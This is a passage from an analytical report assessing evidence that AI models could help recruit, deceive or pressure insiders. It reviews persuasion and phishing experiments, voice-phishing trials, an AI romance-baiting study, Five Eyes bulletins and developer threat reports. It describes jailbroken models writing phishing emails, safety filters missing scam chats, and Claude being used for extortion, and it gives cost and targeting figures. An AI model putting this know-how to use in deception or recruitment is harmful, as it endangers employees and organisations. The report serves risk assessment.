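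A profile may add less to a conversation than to an advert, though none of these trials tested that directly. An advert can't respond to its reader, so tailoring it requires a profile. In a conversation, people reveal their concerns as they go, and a model can adapt to them even without a profile.

None of this explains why Salvi's result differs from Hackenburg's, since both measured opinions after a conversation with a model that had personal information. One possible reason is that Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little room for facts and may have made its choice of argument matter more. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, given the small groups. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts call their earlier finding of no benefit from demographic tailoring a possible lower bound, and expect other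 experiments to find an advantage. There are also few studies to draw on. Of those reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), only one explicitly used personalisation.

For political opinions, the largest trial is probably the best guide, and it suggests that giving a model a basic profile of the person adds little. But such a profile contains almost nothing a recruiter could use as leverage. It might include an employee's age, education and politics, but not that her firm has just cancelled the project she cared about. The closest information any of these models had was a person's own reasons for an opinion on public policy.

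These trials varied only what the model said, but leverage can also change what a recruiter offers. A man with a hidden debt may accept money that a colleague would refuse however well the recruiter worded the offer. Small effects from tailored arguments therefore don't show that bribes or threats based on personal information would fail.

### From a changed mind to a harmful act

A recruiter needs people to act, and a change of opinion poorly predicts whether they will. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

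Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on people's opinions was almost unrelated to the effect on how many signed, with a correlation of 0.05. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Leading people through a series of small commitments, a principle that Burkett recommends to intelligence officers, added 20.6 points. A model free to combine all the strategies added 23.7. The choice of strategy therefore made only a modest difference to what people did.

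Whether people already supported the petition seems to have mattered more. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported it, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already had.

If recruitment works in a similar way, profiles may be most useful for choosing whom to approach. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 20 of whom have a serious grievance, and that 5% of those 20 would agree to a harmful request, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. A recruiter who approached all 20 would expect one to agree, while one who approached 20 employees at random would expect about 0.04. Tailored wording that raised every success rate by a tenth would matter far less than finding the right 20 people. Profiling could therefore be dangerous even if tailored messages are hardly more persuasive than generic ones.

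Trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language or personality while it asked for charitable donations. This changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they reported, but had no consistent effect on what they gave. Asking volunteers whether they trusted a model therefore doesn't establish whether they would do what it wanted.

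The acts in these experiments also differ in kind from betraying an employer. Signing a petition or giving up part of a £1 bonus is lawful, and the organisers had invited people to do it. Most people also think giving to charity is good, which helps the persuader, whereas an engineer's conscience would make it harder for a recruiter to obtain secret designs. A model's success at raising 21 pence for Save the Children is therefore no basis for estimating how often it could overcome the inhibitions that Heuer describes.

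### Do the trials understate or overstate the risk?

A determined recruiter could probably do better than these models did. Ethics rules kept the researchers from using threats, bribes or real secrets. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the model under non-explicit steering was also told not to deceive. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test higher-stakes situations ethically and plans to study audio, video and models that can take actions.

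Recruiters could also train a model to be more persuasive. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Using its predictions to choose replies raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. A recruiter who did this with a downloaded model would not have to get past a commercial developer's safeguards.

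Averages matter less to a recruiter than to a political campaign, which needs to persuade thousands of people. Among the people who took the quiz with Claude, some went along with it on only 10% of questions and others on all of them, and a recruiter may need only one person from the second group. A recruiter can also return to the same person for months, whereas the longest of these conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

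The strongest reason to think the trials overstate the risk is that the researchers paid people to take part. An employee who gets a message from a stranger can ignore it, as many people do in field trials of deception. Akbulut's participants had to exchange at least five messages with the model, and most of the other trials also required some conversation. The participants also had no employer to protect and no security training to make them suspicious.

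The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Their effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A source who has second thoughts by the next meeting is of little use to a recruiter and may be dangerous. Loyalty to an employer or a country may also be harder to shift than an opinion about school uniforms. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant on subjects where people held strong views, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

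Which set of arguments is more convincing depends on whether the insider knows they are being recruited. The trials probably overstate how often a conversation would persuade someone to knowingly commit a crime, because the participants had so little to lose. They are a better guide to unwitting recruitment. If Marta believes she is answering a market researcher's harmless questions, the stakes seem low to her, as they did to the quiz takers who trusted Claude's wrong answers.

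Even then, a recruiter would need to know how often people report such a conversation to the security office. These trials measured opinions, signatures, payments and answers, but not whether people would have reported the model.

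## Can models deceive people in realistic phishing, phone and long-term contact?

Trials of social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving information, access or money, are closer to the recruitment of an unwitting insider than the persuasion trials are. Volunteers in the persuasion trials had agreed to a conversation and knew roughly what it was about, while an unwitting insider doesn't know who is really contacting her or why. Most social engineering trials use phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender or caller to get someone to click a link or disclose information. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at one person.

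### Researching people and then writing to them

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) combined researching a person with using the findings to deceive them, which most experiments study separately. The researchers recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants gave their university and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails were phishing and that software had recorded their clicks. An ethics board had approved the deception.

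For the two groups that received AI emails, an agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, usually from two to five sources. It never refused to research anyone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email tailored to the profile. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the researchers rated 88% of the profiles as correct and sufficient. Another 8% were about the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person.

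Those figures are probably higher than a recruiter would get with ordinary employees. Participants had already supplied the two facts that make it easy to identify someone with a common name, and more public information is available about academics than about most people. The example "vulnerability profile" in the preprint lists research interests, a paper and some colleagues, but no need, grievance or secret. The experiment didn't test whether the agent could recognise information it could use as leverage.

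The researchers assigned participants to four groups at random. The counts below are the ones that match the published percentages.

| Email | People who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic spam, lightly edited | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Researched and written by AI | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The AI and the experts tied, but the groups were so small that either could really be ahead by 25 percentage points. A formatting mistake may also have helped the experts, and without it the AI might have done better than them. Links appeared in an unintended expanded form in 11 of the experts' emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

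The experts also hadn't researched anyone. They wrote a single email that suited university people in general, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to their whole group. About 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said that the personal content had made them trust the email. But the experts' email got just as many clicks as the dozens tailored to individuals, so the experiment doesn't show that the profiles helped.

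### What the AI saved

The AI's clearest advantage was that it saved time and money. Two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four people and needed about 23 minutes for each profile and 10 for each email. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes per person, and the fully automated version cost about four cents per person. At those rates, covering a firm with 1,000 employees would take 560 hours by hand or cost $40 with full automation.

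Heiding and colleagues also estimated what a criminal would earn. In their model, the expected income from an email is the payoff from a successful fraud ($136) multiplied by the chance of a click and by the share of clicks that lead to money. They had no credible figure for that share, so they used rates from ordinary online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. At the median of 2.35%, an AI email and an expert's email each bring in about $1.70, but the expert's takes half an hour and the AI's takes a minute. A criminal using the AI would therefore earn $66 an hour more than the average US wage, while one without it would earn $31 an hour less.

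Building the tool would cost about $16,000 by the paper's estimate. A criminal who could otherwise earn the global average wage would recover this after targeting 2,832 people at the highest conversion rate, or 45,860 at the lowest. The paper's best-known economic claim, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, depends on these guesses.

The researchers point out that the economic model does not cover espionage, because a spy wants information whose value is hard to put in dollars. One engineer with the right files could be worth more than thousands of clicks, so the break-even point hardly matters to an intelligence service. The time saved does matter, given the hours of preparation that Burkett describes, but the saving applies only to the research and the first message. The experiment ended at the click, so it did not test the months of contact that follow, which are the most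 demanding part of a recruitment.

### Did models get better, and do the details help?

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment with 112 participants, found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails. The rate was 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote with an expert method, and 19% to 28% for generic ones. A year later, AI and experts had similar click rates. This doesn't necessarily show rapid progress by AI, because the experts' rate had fallen by more than the AI's had risen, and both the emails and the participants were different.

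The journal version wrongly compares the 88% of profiles that were accurate with a 2023 figure of 25%, which is the share of that year's emails whose wording needed no changes. The matching figure for 2024 is 71%, which is still a large improvement.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now far behind the best models. The later trials used different audiences and channels, so there is no good estimate of how a current model would do in the same test.

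In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal details make phishing emails more effective. They asked 180 US workers for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight simulated phishing emails for each worker, at four levels of detail ranging from the workplace's name alone to all the information collected. The workers, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, said how convincing each one was and what they would do with it.

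Each extra level of detail made an email 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that a worker would choose to click by 28%. The odds roughly double from the lowest level to the highest, so if 20% would click on the least detailed email, about 34% would click on the most detailed. Workers who wouldn't click also became less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it, which would help a recruiter avoid detection.

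However, wrong or vague details raised suspicion. The workers had supplied the details themselves, so a model working from old posts and stolen files would probably make more such mistakes. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also suggests that personal detail helps the attacker. Among 35 AI emails based on public social media, readers found the more personal ones less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49). Neither study observed what people do in a real inbox.

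These effects look bigger than the tiny gains from personalised political arguments. A plausible reason is that a colleague's name makes a stranger look like someone who belongs, but doesn't make an argument stronger. That helps a recruiter start a conversation under a false identity, though it gives them nothing to offer the target or threaten them with.

### People who weren't expecting an email

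The students and researchers who clicked 54% of the time had signed up to receive emails. Employees in the middle of a working day are harder to catch. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long field study from before the current chatbots, found that employees clicked on 5.67% of 117,864 simulated phishing emails. These employees received several emails each, so this rate per email isn't directly comparable with the 54% of people who clicked after receiving one. The study also found that 4,260 employees reported at least one of the emails, which most of the AI trials didn't measure.

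*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI phishing on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had consented to "a behavioral study on emails". Each received one to three emails written by commercial models whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails.

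Heiding and Lermen describe those 12 people as compromised, although the link led straight to an explanation of the study and nobody lost anything. Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails written by Meta's model, but 12 clicks are too few to establish which model is the most deceptive. No group received human-written emails, so the trial doesn't show that AI made a difference. It's also unclear whether age did. In the company study, employees over 60 were among the least likely to fall for phishing, though people who still work at that age may differ from residents of a seniors' community.

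An experiment with human callers gives a better idea of how people react when they haven't volunteered. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented a government agency and had it contact 644 people with an average age of 85.6. All belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but the researchers didn't seek separate consent for the experiment because asking would have revealed the deception. An ethics board approved this on the understanding that participants would be debriefed afterwards. The pandemic disrupted the debriefing, which was still unfinished when the results came out two years later.

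Of the 644 people, 441 neither answered the phone nor called back. Another 97 spoke to the caller but were sceptical, and 106 went along with the call. About 12% of the whole group gave away personal information.

The success rate is 16% among everyone contacted, or 52% among the 203 people who entered a conversation. Trials with volunteers who have agreed to talk produce something like the second figure, but a recruiter who approaches strangers should expect something like the first. To predict results in the field, a tester therefore has to know how many people would ignore the approach.

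### Phone calls from a model

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports the phone trial closest to an insider's situation ("vishing" is phishing by voice). The researchers recruited 240 people from a survey platform who had opted in to studies involving deception. Each played the secretary of an invented company and took three calls from a system built on GPT-4 Turbo. Two calls were innocent. In the third, the caller pretended to have a good reason for needing the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or her social security number. These details were all fictitious. Participants learned only afterwards that the callers were AI.

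Overall, 124 of the 240 people (52%) gave the information away. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told them beforehand. Of the 60 who were told only to behave professionally, 46 (77%) disclosed it. Of another 60 who were told that callers had already tricked the company's staff and that employees were responsible for protecting its information, 20 (33%) disclosed it. Of the 116 people who gave nothing useful away, 48 followed ordinary office procedure instead of refusing, by referring the caller to a colleague or asking for an email.

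Real secretaries might do better or worse than the participants did. The participants had no loyalty to the fictional company and had been told to help callers. But they had also heard the warning only a few minutes earlier, while most employees' security training is months old. The trial had no human callers, so it is unclear how 52% compares with what a human con artist would achieve.

Longer calls succeeded less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that extra time gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong, which would make it harder to recruit someone slowly by phone. But some calls may have been longer because the person resisted.

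In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) asked 4,100 US adults whether they would comply with scam calls after hearing recordings or reading transcripts. Overall, 16.5% said that they would or might, compared with 36% for calls about a relative in distress. The best AI voices were rated about as highly as human ones, and how persuasive the caller seemed was the best predictor of compliance. The researchers conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman skill. Participants were only imagining their response, and people may act quite differently when they believe a call is real.

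Voice cloning may matter more for recruitment than these averages suggest. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in a simulated scam in which one person's cloned voice called the other from a familiar number. The participants found it highly persuasive, though 14 people are too few to estimate a success rate. Some American spies were recruited by friends or relatives they trusted, and a cloned voice lets a model exploit the same kind of trust without spending months building it. The deception may collapse as soon as the two people next speak, so it suits a single urgent request much better than a lasting arrangement.

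### A week of conversation

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which scammers befriend or court someone over weeks or months and then push them into a fake investment. It resembles the slow development of a source more than any other fraud that researchers have tried to automate. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside the business. Most were low-level workers, and many of those workers had been trafficked. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff did nothing but find victims and chat with them. The next section covers how much of this work criminals have already handed to AI.

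Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the chatting. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its contacts, 22 of whom finished. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each would message two people for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One of the two was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had an invented life story, kept notes on earlier conversations, and paused and made typing errors as a person might. The other was a person who had six hours of training and followed a similar plan. All conversations stayed platonic.

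The ethics board approved the deception on condition that the researchers screen volunteers for distress, monitor the chats daily, and explain everything at the end. The researchers reported that nobody was harmed, but one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

On questionnaires at the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the sense of connection (p = 0.020), but was not significant for reliability (p = 0.076). This matters for recruitment because a source who is taking risks for a handler needs to believe the handler is reliable as well as feel close to them.

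On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Whether this difference is statistically significant depends on how many people installed both apps. It is if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's (p = 0.03), but not if none of them did (p = 0.18). The AI also recommended a different kind of app, a productivity tool rather than the human's puzzle game, and some people may just have preferred the productivity tool.

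The human partners were beginners who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, while the AI was always attentive. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The comparison suggests that attention matters a lot and that a model can give plenty of it. It is only weak evidence that the model is better at winning trust than a professional case officer, who might spend years learning how.

A few participants suspected that they were talking to an AI, but it persuaded them otherwise. Once participants knew that one of their partners had been a machine, 20 of the 22 could tell which. Suspicion therefore seems to depend less on how well the AI imitates a person than on whether people think to question what they are talking to. Employees whose firm has warned them about AI recruiters might notice much sooner.

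Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the study also skipped the first contact, when many people ignore a stranger. They add that their interviewees all said scam bosses hand the final request for money to senior staff because it is too important to leave to beginners. Exploiting trust is a different skill from winning it, and asking people to accept a harmless app is an easy test of whether a model can exploit it.

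### How far is this from recruitment?

Success meant something different in each kind of trial.

| What the person did | What it cost them | What a recruited insider would face |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | A second, with no obvious risk | Further requests, perhaps for years |
| Said they would or might obey a caller | Nothing, since the call was hypothetical | Having to act |
| Gave a caller an invented password | Breaking the rules of an invented employer | Possible dismissal or prison |
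| Installed an app for a new friend | A few minutes | Harm to colleagues, an employer or a country |

Phishing is in some ways an alternative to recruitment. An attacker who can get into a network through one careless employee doesn't need an insider. Recruitment is worth the effort when the secret is in someone's head, or when the attacker needs a person who can get information repeatedly. A high click rate shows that phishing is easy, but it is poor evidence of how easy recruitment is.

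Repeated contact also makes discovery more likely. If an employee has a 3% chance of reporting any one contact with a recruiter, a single phishing email will probably go unreported, but the chance of at least one report over 30 contacts is about 60%, assuming each report is independent of the others. In practice, the chance of a report could fall as the employee comes to trust the recruiter, or rise as the requests become odder. Gressel's experiment might have detected either effect if it had given participants someone to report to.

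Like the results of the persuasion trials, these apply best to insiders who never realise who they are helping. A secretary who reads her password to a fake IT technician is deceived in the same way in the experiment as she would be at work. In that trial, a third of the people who heard the strongest warning disclosed the information anyway. Most of them presumably didn't feel that they were breaking the rule, since the caller had a plausible reason to ask.

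That excuse becomes less plausible over a longer relationship. Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst, was wrong about which country he was helping but knew that he was breaking the law. A false identity can hide the recruiter and the real customer from Marta, the invented engineer, but it can't easily hide the word "confidential" on a design document. She might chat for months with a supposed market researcher about her industry and still stop at the first request for a file.

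These trials provide the least evidence on whether someone who has grown attached to a contact would refuse to break a rule for them. Figueiredo's participants had a rule to break but spoke to the caller for ten minutes at most. Gressel's participants had a week to grow attached to their new friend, but no rule prohibited installing an app. An experiment that combined the two, with a week of friendship followed by a request the volunteers had been told to refuse, would resemble recruitment much more closely than either trial.

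## Has AI already been used to recruit or pressure people?

In real cases, unlike in experiments, the hardest thing to establish is often whether a model wrote the messages. A fake recruiter's message looks much the same either way, and spies and criminals don't publish their methods.

The evidence comes in three grades. AI use is documented if someone has seen the model's logs or output, or a user has admitted it. It is inferred if an observer concludes from the scale or style of an operation that AI was probably involved. It is predicted if experts expect it but cite no case.

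### Job adverts from Chinese military intelligence

The most authoritative public account of online recruitment is *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin that the domestic security services of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published on 3 June 2026. According to the bulletin, Chinese military intelligence officers pose as consultants or human resources staff for companies that claim to be outside China. They advertise for foreign-policy and defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and use CVs to rank applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information. Any interview takes place online. Applicants then write a trial report on a topic such as trade or the Indo-Pacific.

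After that, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app. The writer gets a few hundred to several thousand dollars for each report, often from the account of someone they have never dealt with.

Many recruits seem not to realise what is happening until late. *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, a statement from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), warns that by the time people grow suspicious, they have often shared things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The early requests don't have to involve secrets. *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), an announcement from Canada's intelligence service (CSIS), explains that the "non-public" information recruiters press for includes unclassified material on policy and military capabilities. A tester who counted only handing over classified documents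 as harmful would miss most of what these recruiters first ask for.

Recruiters used to write to likely people directly, but according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, they now increasingly wait for people to answer an advert. This makes some of the abilities researchers have tested in models less important. Applicants give their real names and attach a CV, so recruiters don't have to work out who wrote a pseudonymous post. Because applicants wrote first, they are also less likely to ignore a reply than someone who hears from a stranger. Experiments on volunteers who have already agreed to talk may therefore be a better guide to this kind of recruitment than to a cold approach.

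The bulletin contains little evidence that an outsider could check. It names no recruits or cover companies, and does not give the number of people the recruiters approached or the number who agreed. The agencies say only that they have identified people who did this, and that prosecutions, job losses and withdrawn security clearances followed. China's foreign ministry told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated".

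### What the courts add

Two American prosecutions support the bulletin's account. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs. Most came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. According to the Justice Department, his handlers told him to find out whether people were unhappy at work or short of money. He was looking for leverage, and the people he spoke to sometimes told him about such problems themselves.

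Yeo also told investigators that the networking site was "relentless" in suggesting new contacts. Its recommendation system, a form of AI, helped him find potential recruits years before ChatGPT existed. But it isn't much of a precedent for a model that chooses targets by their weaknesses, because the site only suggested people he might know or want to know.

Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, received a seven-year prison sentence in 2025. Someone posing as a client from a geopolitical consultancy had found him through a freelance work site shortly after he obtained his clearance, and first asked him to analyze what the war in Ukraine meant for Taiwan. The contact later asked for military documents, and Schultz earned about $42,000. He told the contact that he wished he could be Jason Bourne, the fictional spy. Money and a wish for recognition both motivated him, as they did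 many of the recent spies in Herbig's data. Prosecutors did not attribute any of the recruiting to a language model.

A more recent case involves a Russian charged with stalking staff of Palantir, a US software company (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). According to the podcast episode *The Russian accused of spying on Palantir from Starbucks* (Smashing Security, 2026), someone had recruited him on the messaging app Telegram for $15,000. If the charge is true, he was an outsider who agreed to watch insiders for money.

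The Five Eyes bulletin doesn't mention AI. Semafor, a news site, reported that the alert reflected concern that Beijing was using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers. That may be right, since language models can cheaply write thousands of adverts and sort the CVs that come back. But an office of junior staff could do the same work, so AI use in this campaign remains an inference until someone publishes evidence of it.

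### What OpenAI saw in its users' accounts

AI developers can see what people type into their models, which security services usually can't. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI*, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. The users had the model write posts and biographies for these characters and translate messages between Chinese and English. They also had it write what looked like marketing material for a service that used social engineering to recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI judged that this material was consistent with what the characters were doing online.

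OpenAI's February 2026 report describes another set of accounts, also probably Chinese, used to draft emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. These invitations clearly resemble what the Five Eyes bulletin describes.

These documented cases are the best public evidence that people use AI in attempts at recruitment. The model's contribution was fairly modest. It supplied fluent English and plausible characters, which a competent translator could also have supplied at greater cost. The reports don't show it choosing whom to approach or working out what would persuade them. They also don't establish that anyone was recruited. In the 2025 case, the users had ChatGPT analyse a letter addressed to a US senator, but OpenAI could not confirm that they ever sent it.

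The small number of such cases doesn't show that few exist, because companies publish only the ones they catch and choose to publicise. A developer can monitor only its own service, so it can't see what a spy does with a downloaded open-weight model. Monitoring can also miss conversations on the developer's own service. When Gressel and colleagues ran their romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, the filters flagged none of them, probably because a patient, friendly chat contains nothing that looks harmful.

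### What practitioners expect

People who have worked in intelligence mostly expect AI to do far more than this. SCSP argued in September 2025 that AI could assist every stage of recruitment within one to three years. In its account, software would search large datasets for people with access and a motive, carry on hundreds of conversations at once, and draft a pitch around each person's grievances. A human officer would still make the final decision to recruit.

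The think tank based this view on workshops with intelligence officials, former practitioners, lawyers and people from the AI industry, and on its own reading of unclassified sources. The report illustrates the view with a story, written by a language model, about an officer's working day in 2028. Her AI system finds a foreign researcher who posts anonymously about his ethical doubts, chats with him for about a week, and hands him over to her once he seems willing to talk. Because the story is fiction, the system's correct judgement of the researcher isn't evidence that a real system could judge people well.

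SCSP is less clear about what is happening now. It states that all of America's main adversaries are already moving to deploy such tools for human intelligence, but in the next sentence it forecasts that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran will begin using them.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan (2026) also expects AI to help officers persuade potential sources. Mulligan served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America. He thinks human sources will become more valuable, for three reasons. Cheap AI will give every country good technical surveillance, so a well-placed person will offer an advantage rivals can't easily copy. Disinformation will make a source with a long, tested record more valuable. And if AI weakens the security of electronic communications, older methods, such as leaving material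 at a hidden drop site, will return.

If he is right, intelligence services will want more insiders whether or not models help to recruit them. But his last reason also counts against recruitment by chatbot, because it depends on electronic messages.

Mulligan also points out that AI can help people deceive a recruiter. Plenty of people have a job title that suggests access to secrets and would like some extra income. With a language model, they can invent a career, colleagues and an endless supply of false intelligence. A service that advertises for analysts and sorts the CVs by likely access invites this kind of fraud. The easier it becomes to approach thousands of people, the more time the service may have to spend finding out which of those who accept are genuine.

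Mulligan writes that many people who work in AI feel conflicted about their work. They may respond less to an appeal to national rivalry than to the argument that one country will develop AI more carefully than another. Researchers sometimes express doubts about their work in public posts, which a model might read to find leverage. But Mulligan describes his article as being about what intelligence officers ought to do and makes few claims about what they are doing, so it counts as prediction, like SCSP's report.

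In November 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch published similar opinions from security experts. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, they say AI makes it quick and cheap to compile a dossier, create convincing social media accounts, invent a cover story and even fake a voice message. They add that spies still rely mainly on real emotional attachment. Сизов (2026), in *Експерти*, another Ukrainian version, quotes Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer who now runs a software company, as saying that spies more often offer friendship than romance. This agrees with Herbig's finding that many recent spies acted partly to please somebody.

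An allegation about Nvidia, the chip designer, prompted the article. According to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026), US officials believe that an associate of Nvidia's chief executive was spying for Beijing. The allegation is unproven and concerns a relationship between two people, so it provides no evidence about AI recruiters.

AI companies have begun to prepare for attempts to recruit or pressure their staff. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives employees counterintelligence training, including on people who feign romantic interest. Constantin reports that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its employees, and that its filing before its stock market listing warned that states and competitors might pressure them. These precautions don't show who the companies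 expect to do the recruiting, or whether they expect it to be an AI.

### Extortion with a model's help

The best-documented case of someone using a model to find leverage in stolen data is one of criminal extortion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. He threatened to publish the stolen data unless they paid.

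Claude did much of the work. It helped decide which data to steal, went through the victims' financial records to judge how much they could pay, and wrote ransom notes designed to alarm them. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's investigators also published a reconstruction of the kind of plan the criminal was using. Its options included extorting the organisation, selling the data and pressuring individuals who appeared in it.

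This case comes close to three of the tasks in the recruitment cycle, because Claude found facts, judged which ones gave the criminal leverage, and helped turn them into a threat. But the victims were mostly organisations. Almost any hospital fears the publication of its patients' records, so Claude didn't need to understand any particular person. It would have needed a kind of judgement that nobody has measured to pick out the one employee in those records who would hand over a password to keep his wife from seeing a letter. Anthropic's report also doesn't establish how many victims paid.

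The same report covers a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 users a month, that offered Claude's help in writing emotionally intelligent messages for romance scams. Gressel and colleagues interviewed people inside scam operations, who said language models were already widely used there. So there is also documented evidence that criminals use AI for part of the work of winning trust. It is harder to say how much of that work AI does, since a worker who uses a model to polish his English still builds the relationship himself.

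North Korea has used models to place insiders rather than recruit them. According to Anthropic, North Korean workers, some of whom could not write basic code or professional English without help, used Claude to create false identities, pass technical interviews and do the work at large American companies. In a filing that Constantin quotes, Anthropic says applicants with false identities have targeted it too. Employers who watch only for attempts to recruit their staff could miss people who get hired under false identities.

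An article in Scientific American argues that people tell companion chatbots about their sexual tastes, their troubles at work and sometimes their projects, and that a hostile government could use the transcripts for blackmail. No recruiter is known to have done this. A model would have to infer much less from stolen transcripts than from a data broker's file, because people would have described their worries in their own words.

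### Bribing insiders without AI

Criminals already recruit employees, and the cases that have become public mostly involve a simple offer of money.

| Year | Who received the offer | What the recruiter wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A Tesla employee in Nevada | To plant malicious software, for $1 million | He reported it, and the FBI arrested the recruiter |
| 2025 | Coinbase's support workers outside the US | Copies of customers' personal data | They copied data on almost 70,000 customers |
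| 2025 | An employee of C&M Software in Brazil | His password and further help, for about $2,700 | Thieves took at least $100 million |
| 2025 | Joe Tidy, a BBC journalist | Access through his laptop, for a share of the ransom | He told his employer and wrote about it |

The details come from US prosecutors, Coinbase, Brazilian police and the BBC respectively. None of them gives evidence that the recruiters used a language model or other AI.

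The recruiters seem to have known little about the people they approached. The C&M employee told police that a man who stopped him outside a bar already knew what the employee did for a living. The criminal who wrote to Tidy claimed to represent a ransomware gang and raised his offer from 15% of the ransom to 25%, apparently without noticing that Tidy was a reporter who covers cybercrime. A model with a search engine would probably have caught that mistake. But the smallest bribe in the table led to the largest theft, and nothing in the employee's account suggests that recruiting him depended on a secret or a detailed profile.

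This complicates tests built around personal vulnerabilities. If a few thousand dollars and a job title are sometimes enough, a model that is poor at recognising leverage could still be useful to a criminal, as long as it can identify people with the right access and make many offers. Testers should compare any tailored approach with a plain offer of money. The table doesn't show how often a plain offer works, because it leaves out nearly everyone who refused.

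Companies may recruit each other's employees in much the same way. Spies, Lies & Cybercrime's *How to Catch a Mole* recounts the sworn statement of Keith O'Brien, a former employee of the payroll company Rippling. O'Brien alleges that the chief executive of Rippling's rival Deel recruited him as a paid spy, and that Deel's executives told him to use code words and encrypted apps. Deel has denied wrongdoing. In O'Brien's account, one person recruited him and other people handled him afterwards.

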